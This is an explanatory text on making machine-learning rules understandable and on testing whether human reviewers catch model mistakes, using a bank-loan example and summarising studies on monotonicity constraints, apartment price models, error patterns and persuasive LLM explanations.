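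The students needed about five minutes for the first relation, including naming it, and less for the later ones. Those who named a relation correctly were generally faster than those who named it wrongly, except for "ancestor". The difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather" without the extra concept (p = .007). Muggleton and colleagues suggest that a program could treat a long pause as a sign that the reader is struggling and offer some examples of the concept.

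The figures for "grandfather" need some caution. The definition with *p1* printed in both papers describes a parent of someone's father, which includes the paternal grandmother and leaves out the maternal grandfather. If students saw it in this form, some of the 46 incorrect names may have been reasonable answers. This could also be why fewer students recognised "grandfather" than the more complicated "great-grandparent".

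An intermediate concept such as "reliable payer" is worth defining if the bank's officers already think in those terms and it replaces the same group of conditions in many places. It would barely shorten a two-line rule.

### Rules that contradict what doctors know

A rule can use only familiar facts and still conflict with what its readers know about them. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, found this problem when they used learning programs to screen patients for early dementia. Their data contained each patient's age, sex and education, and the answers to two standard tests in which patients, for example, give the date or repeat an address they heard a few minutes earlier. Doctors usually add up the mistakes and compare the total with a threshold. The learned models were more accurate than this method, but some of their conditions made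 no sense to a neurologist. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did *not* know the date and did *not* know the name of a nearby street.

The researchers prevented such conditions with *monotonicity constraints*. A relationship is monotonic if raising the input can move the output in only one direction. An expert states the direction for each fact, for example that more mistakes make dementia more likely. When the program looks for a condition to add to a rule, it skips any that contradicts the expert's stated direction.

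The researchers compared the program with and without the constraints on 50 splits of the data, each with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. The unconstrained rule lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 contradicted medical knowledge. The constrained lists averaged 4.30 conditions, none of which contradicted medical knowledge. Accuracy was 90.6% without the constraints and 90.7% with them.

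Nearly half of the conditions in the unconstrained lists were therefore unnecessary for accuracy. Pazzani and colleagues trace them partly to small samples. Each condition added to a rule leaves the program fewer patients to use in choosing the next. Suppose only five patients remain, two with dementia and three without, and a yes-or-no question has nothing to do with dementia. The chance that the answers separate the two groups perfectly is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With twenty such questions, the chance that at least one does so is about 72%, and that question is as likely to point in the wrong direction as in the right one.

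The program also has to pick one condition when several are almost equally good. The researchers cite a 1994 study in which an exhaustive search found more than 25,000 different decision trees that fitted the same 20 examples. With so many models to choose from, a designer can often pick one that makes sense to its readers without losing accuracy.

Pazzani and colleagues (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, then asked experts how willing they would be to use such rules in practice. The study used two data sets, one on dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability in children. On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with constraints, which were at least as accurate as the others.

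This is good evidence that conflict with existing knowledge makes experts less willing to use a rule, and it adds to the experiments on longer rules, whose participants mostly judged subjects they knew little about. But the experts only stated their willingness, and a doctor who likes a rule in a study may still ignore it in the clinic. The study also doesn't show that the experts could apply the acceptable rules faster or with fewer errors. With the rule in view, checking whether a patient knows the date is equally easy whichever answer counts as a bad sign. Someone working from memory, though, might well reverse a condition that seems the wrong way round.

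### When the unfamiliar pattern is true

Constraints can remove real discoveries along with chance patterns. Pazzani and colleagues pointed out that a violation might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain it. In their data, overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the constraints were right. When they reversed every constraint, so that old age, for example, could count only as a sign of health, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but only to 88.1%.

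Suppose the bank's records show that people who have held the same job for more than thirty years repay less often, because many of them retire before the loan ends. An officer would expect a long career to count in an applicant's favour. If the bank builds that expectation into the program as a constraint, the program can't find the exception, and the bank will keep lending to people whose income is about to fall.

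To check whether a constraint hides something like this, the bank can train the model with and without it and compare the two versions only on new cases where they disagree. Say they disagree on 100 of 5,000 loans, and the unconstrained version is right about 65 of the 100. Overall accuracy differs by only 0.6 percentage points, but if the two versions were equally good, the unconstrained one would be right in at least 65 of 100 disagreements only about 0.2% of the time. The bank should then find out what these applicants have in common.

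A pattern can also be real in the records and still be a bad basis for decisions. Perhaps loan officers used to approve low earners only if a relative guaranteed the loan, so the low earners in the records repaid unusually often. A model trained without data on guarantors may then count a low income in an applicant's favour. Deleting that condition makes the rule look sensible, but the rule still doesn't take guarantors into account. Adding guarantors to the data and retraining the model would be better.

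Readers' approval is an unreliable guide here, because they may also object to harmless differences. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people in pictures were in danger from trains. Next to each decision, the AI displayed snippets from other pictures that supposedly contained the same concept. Safety depends mainly on where a person is in relation to the tracks, and much less on whether the person is walking or playing. Müller expected participants to approve of snippets that showed various actions in the right place, since these suggest that the AI has learned a general concept of danger. But they rated the AI lower with these snippets than with ones that matched the picture exactly, and about the same as when all the snippets showed the same wrong action. They did react strongly to snippets that showed people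 in the wrong position relative to the tracks.

The instructions allowed participants to consider how well the snippets matched the picture, which may have encouraged them to give lower ratings for any difference. Even so, a designer who keeps the highest-rated concepts could end up with narrow ones.

### Comparing the model's concepts with the readers'

A project team can look for these problems before it tests the whole model:

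1. *Collect the readers' concepts before they see the model.* The bank gives some officers a stack of past applications with the decisions and asks what they think the decisions depend on. Popowski and colleagues suggest counting how many people mention each feature as a measure of availability. If hardly anyone mentions a feature that the model relies on, the bank has to explain it.
2. *Check whether readers mean the same thing.* The officers separately mark 50 applicants as having a steady job or not. If they often disagree with one another, no definition of "steady job" can suit them all, and the rule should state a fact they can look up.
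3. *Name the model's features in the readers' terms, and compare the two.* Suppose the model records whether someone has been with the same employer for five years, and the bank labels this "steady job". A nurse who moved to another hospital last year has a steady job in most officers' eyes but not in the data. The label "five years with the same employer" is longer but safer, because officers who think they already know what a term means are unlikely to look up its definition.
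4. *Test readers where their concept and the model diverge.* The earlier steps show which misreadings are likely, and the bank can choose test applicants who expose them, as with the clerk who checks only the payment record.
5. *Find out who is right in each kind of disagreement.* If the model is wrong, the bank corrects it. If the model is right and the pattern holds up on new cases, the bank keeps it and prints the exception next to the rule.

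Hospitals often have a head start with the last two steps because they already have written protocols. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, propose comparing learned models with such protocols, which can be written as rules. A program can then list every patient for whom the model and the protocol give different results, and doctors can review those patients first. The hospital still has to ask the doctors what they think, because some of them may depart from the protocol for good reasons.

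## Checking that readers notice the model's mistakes

If doctors have a list of patients on whom a model and a protocol disagree, they know where to look for mistakes. A loan officer usually has no such list and must notice on her own when the rule's output is wrong, seeing only one application, the output and perhaps the rule itself.

Sometimes the output doesn't follow from the rule, for example because of a software fault. An officer who can simulate the rule will catch this if she works out the answer herself. But an output can follow from the rule and still be a bad decision, as with the applicant who resigned yesterday. Simulating the rule doesn't help here, and may reassure the officer because her answer matches the output. To catch the mistake, she has to notice a fact that the rule leaves out and judge that it outweighs the facts the rule uses.

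A model may be very good at predicting who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person. Decision-making researchers call this the broken-leg problem.

### The price of a third bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this problem in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. One version of the model used two features:

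price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model used eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people could see their model's weights, and others saw only the price it predicted, but everyone saw all eight facts. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups on these apartments came from how the model was presented.

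In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they predicted the model's price, saw that price, and estimated the sale price themselves. The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, from the version of the paper published in 2021.

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model's price | Distance between own estimate and model's price | Error in estimating the sale price |
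|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who could see the two-feature model predicted its output best (p < .001). People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none, so practice on ten examples seems to have helped more than a formula with too many terms to work out.

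Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. Their estimates were about as far from the model's price with the small visible model as with the large hidden one (p = .5). Following the two-feature model would have made their estimates more accurate, since its average error on these apartments was about $178,000.

The last two apartments were unusual. The twelfth had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 was for the second and third bathrooms. The researchers had made this apartment up, so it has no true price, but they were confident that the model's price was far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't see them (p = .003), although the researchers had expected them to correct it more.

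The difference was small. Assuming the sizes of people's corrections follow a bell curve, there was about a 55% chance that a random person who couldn't see the weights made a larger correction than a random person who could, where 50% would mean no difference. In the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, the chance was about 60% (p < .001).

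The eleventh apartment was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who didn't in both experiments (p < .001 and p = .008). However, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's price, so the evidence from this apartment is less consistent.

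### Too much on the screen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was one cause, because someone busy with weights and sums may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. They also suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in view. People gave their own estimate while their prediction of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who understood the model had correctly predicted its price, which was far too high. Those who couldn't see the weights had predicted a lower price because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

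In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with the *weight of advice*:

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the final one and *m* the model's price. Someone who moves from $900,000 to $1 million after seeing a price of $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave the small visible model about as much weight as the large hidden one, and about as much weight to prices from a "human expert" as to the same prices from a model.

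This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's estimate for the three-bathroom apartment about as much as the others did (p = .85). Estimating first probably made them look at each apartment properly. But no group in this experiment estimated *after* seeing the model, and the practice round was shorter too, so the evidence that estimating first helped comes from comparing separate experiments.

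The fourth experiment tested this more directly. Its 800 participants used the two-feature model and did not have to predict its price, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red message above each odd apartment, with a note about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and a request to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the price less than people who didn't (p < .001 for both odd apartments). With the message, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them disappeared for one apartment (p = .996) and shrank for the other (p = .10).

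Anchoring on a predicted price can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted without it. Overload fits better, but eight visible weights should then distract people more than two, and the first two experiments found no clear sign of this on the three-bathroom apartment. Perhaps people also find a price more convincing when they can see how the model calculated it.

For a bank, the message is limited because somebody has to know which cases are odd before the software can flag them. A program can easily flag an applicant whose income is twenty times the average, but an applicant who resigned yesterday looks ordinary in the data.

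Visible weights still help the people who build and check a model. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. A bank can likewise have someone with plenty of time search its loan rule for bad decisions before officers start using it.

### Mistakes that people can learn to expect

An officer who works with a model for months may learn when not to trust it, depending on the pattern of its errors. Suppose two models each give the wrong answer for 5% of applicants. The first is wrong about everyone whose contract ends within six months and nobody else, while the second model's errors are scattered. An officer can correct only the first model, even though the two are equally accurate.

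Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with an online game in which people inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin gave a verdict on whether each object was defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but this earned nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

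If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting the verdict earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents

so it pays to accept only when *p* is above 80%.

In one player's game, for example, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After some losses, the player stopped accepting Marvin's verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to avoid those too. The player realized that the problem was small circles of either color, and began to play perfectly, only after another mistake on a small red one.

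Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of the model's errors. Players earned more when one description, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when two were needed, such as "red and square, or small and round". They earned less when the objects had more features, which gave players more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's mistakes also mattered. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on the others, players improved with practice, and eventually almost all made the best choice. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, only about half of the choices were the best ones, and practice hardly helped. The payments may explain part of this difference, because the mistakes outside the pattern reduced the average value of accepting a verdict there from 4 cents to 1, so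 a cautious player lost little by refusing.

Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results describe the more successful players. The players also learned after every choice whether it had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out about the people she refused, so she is unlikely to discover even a simple pattern from that feedback.

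The bank could look for the pattern in its records and tell her. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Bansal and colleagues' recommendation applies earlier, when the bank chooses between models, because a slightly less accurate model can lead to better decisions if its users can predict its errors.

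### Explanations that also sell wrong advice

Many systems explain each output instead of showing the whole model. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of explaining a program's recommended insulin dose to healthy people who imagined that they had diabetes and had to choose a dose. A rule-based explanation might be that the dose is low because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would be normal above 30. An example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right.

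The researchers expected the rules to improve understanding and decisions without persuading people much, because a rule alone gives no reason to think the advice is correct. The rules improved understanding only slightly. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that their explanations covered only what mattered for a single decision and gave no underlying reason. A patient who knows that the threshold is 10 degrees still doesn't know why cold weather should call for less insulin, and so can't recognize the cases where it shouldn't.

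Another 2021 study led by Bansal similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

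The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy (p = .44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03). Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by banning sales talk. In an exploratory analysis, people followed wrong predictions more often when they had an explanation, and the increase was at least as large as for correct predictions.

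The accuracy result doesn't rule out a small benefit. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people followed both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 3.5 points from the right predictions and fall by 1.5 from the wrong ones. An experiment with 80 people per kind of explanation could easily fail to detect a net gain of two points. But people would be more accurate because they deferred more to an AI that is usually right, and they would catch fewer of its mistakes.

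Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to answer. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, so the full delay was longer. The researchers generated the predictions and explanations with GPT-4o in March 2025. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, though they have not tested the newer models' explanations on people.

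### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people stop thinking once they see a model's answer, a designer can make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three ways of doing this: making people decide before they saw the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and making them ask for it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more than others.

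Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bo and colleagues compared ways to help people rely on language models appropriately. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help, while some other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose deciding first adds 20 seconds to each of 1,000 loan applications and helps officers catch ten more of the rule's mistakes. The officers then spend about five and a half more hours in total, or 33 minutes per extra mistake caught. That is worthwhile for a bank that loses thousands of dollars on a bad loan, but not for a factory that makes cheap screws.

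The loss of goodwill is harder to estimate. Officers who resent the extra step may enter any answer to get to the advice, so the step takes time without catching mistakes. The bank can check for this by recording the first answers. If they are no better than guesses, or officers enter them within two seconds, the step isn't working. The bank could then ask for a first decision only on large loans or unusual applications, where officers are more likely to see the point of it.

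### Advice that is quick to check

AI advice led to better decisions in a recent experiment on court files, perhaps because people could check it against the evidence. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the other side by *default judgment*. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check whether a debt collector's file, which averages about 55 pages, meets more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

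One assistant uses a language model to check seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, it gives a verdict and quotes the passages it relied on, with links to the pages. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the file.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. On average, students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often (p = .0001) and took 12.8 seconds (about a quarter) less per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted wrong verdicts that students without the assistant would have avoided.

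Checking a quotation is faster than finding it, and the biggest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact. An explanation of why a student will probably fail a course gives the reader nothing to look up. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because they differ in task, participants and the accuracy of the AI. Quotations are also less useful for checking a claim that something is missing from the file, because the reader still has to search for it.

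Results for two of the requirements show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people notice defects. Each group made 204 reviews, and the counts below follow from the rates Worledge and colleagues report.

| | Debtor's address is proven | Amount requested matches the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of defective files | 19 | 18 |
| Defects caught, without and with AI | 13 → 12 | 11 → 17 |
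| False alarms, without and with AI | 25 → 9 | 13 → 18 |
| Accuracy, without and with AI | 85% → 92% | 90% → 91% |

Students' accuracy on the address rose by seven points because they raised far fewer false alarms, even though they caught one fewer defect. On the amount, they caught six more defects but raised five more false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed. Worledge and colleagues warn that there were too few defects to conclude much about how often people catch them. Students, who had ten minutes per case, may also check more carefully than court staff, who have four.

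### Planting mistakes in the test

To test whether its officers notice the model's mistakes, the bank has to deliberately include some in the applications they review, because a random batch might contain only one or two.

The bank first collects cases in which the rule's decision is clearly wrong. It can search the rule for weaknesses, as the apartment researchers did, and ask experienced officers for cases they remember. An unpaid loan does not by itself show that the decision was wrong, because a sensible loan can also go bad. The officer must be able to find the reason the decision is wrong in the application, such as a letter confirming that the applicant has resigned.

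Some planted mistakes should be refusals, such as refusing an applicant whose only missed payment was the bank's fault. Otherwise an officer could catch every mistake by refusing everyone. The bank should also include a few outputs that don't follow from the rule, and score them separately, because officers need different skills to catch them.

It then mixes, say, eight planted mistakes in random order with 32 correct decisions, and doesn't tell officers how many mistakes to expect. They use the same screen and time limit as in their normal job. A second group sees the outputs without the rule, because the apartment experiments give reason to check whether displaying the rule helps or hurts.

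Each officer gets two scores:

- The *catch rate* is the share of the rule's wrong decisions that the officer overrides.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of its correct decisions that the officer overrides.

The specification needs a limit for each. If it requires officers to catch at least seven of the eight mistakes, an officer who catches half of such mistakes on average has a 3.5% chance of passing. An officer who catches 90% would still fail about 19% of the time, so the bank may want to plant more than eight.

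The two scores also show what the officers' checks are worth. If the rule is right about a share *p* of applications, and officers have a catch rate *C* and a false-alarm rate *F*, the share of correct final decisions is

*p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose *p* is 95%, and an officer catches 80% of the rule's mistakes but raises false alarms on 6% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 applications, she prevents 40 of the rule's 50 mistakes and adds 57 of her own. Her final decisions are right 93.3% of the time, compared with 95% if she accepted all the rule's decisions. Her checks can still save the bank money if the mistakes she prevents are more expensive than the ones she adds. If the rule's mistakes cost $2,000 each on average and hers cost $300, she saves $80,000 and loses about $17,000. If the costs were equal, the bank would do better without her checks.

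Planted mistakes are more frequent than real ones, and officers who know they are taking a test may look harder. The bank can get a more realistic figure by occasionally adding a made-up application to normal work, with a safeguard against paying out money. It should also repeat the test whenever it retrains the model. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a more accurate update made people's decisions worse because it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old version. The new test should therefore include mistakes that only the new version makes.
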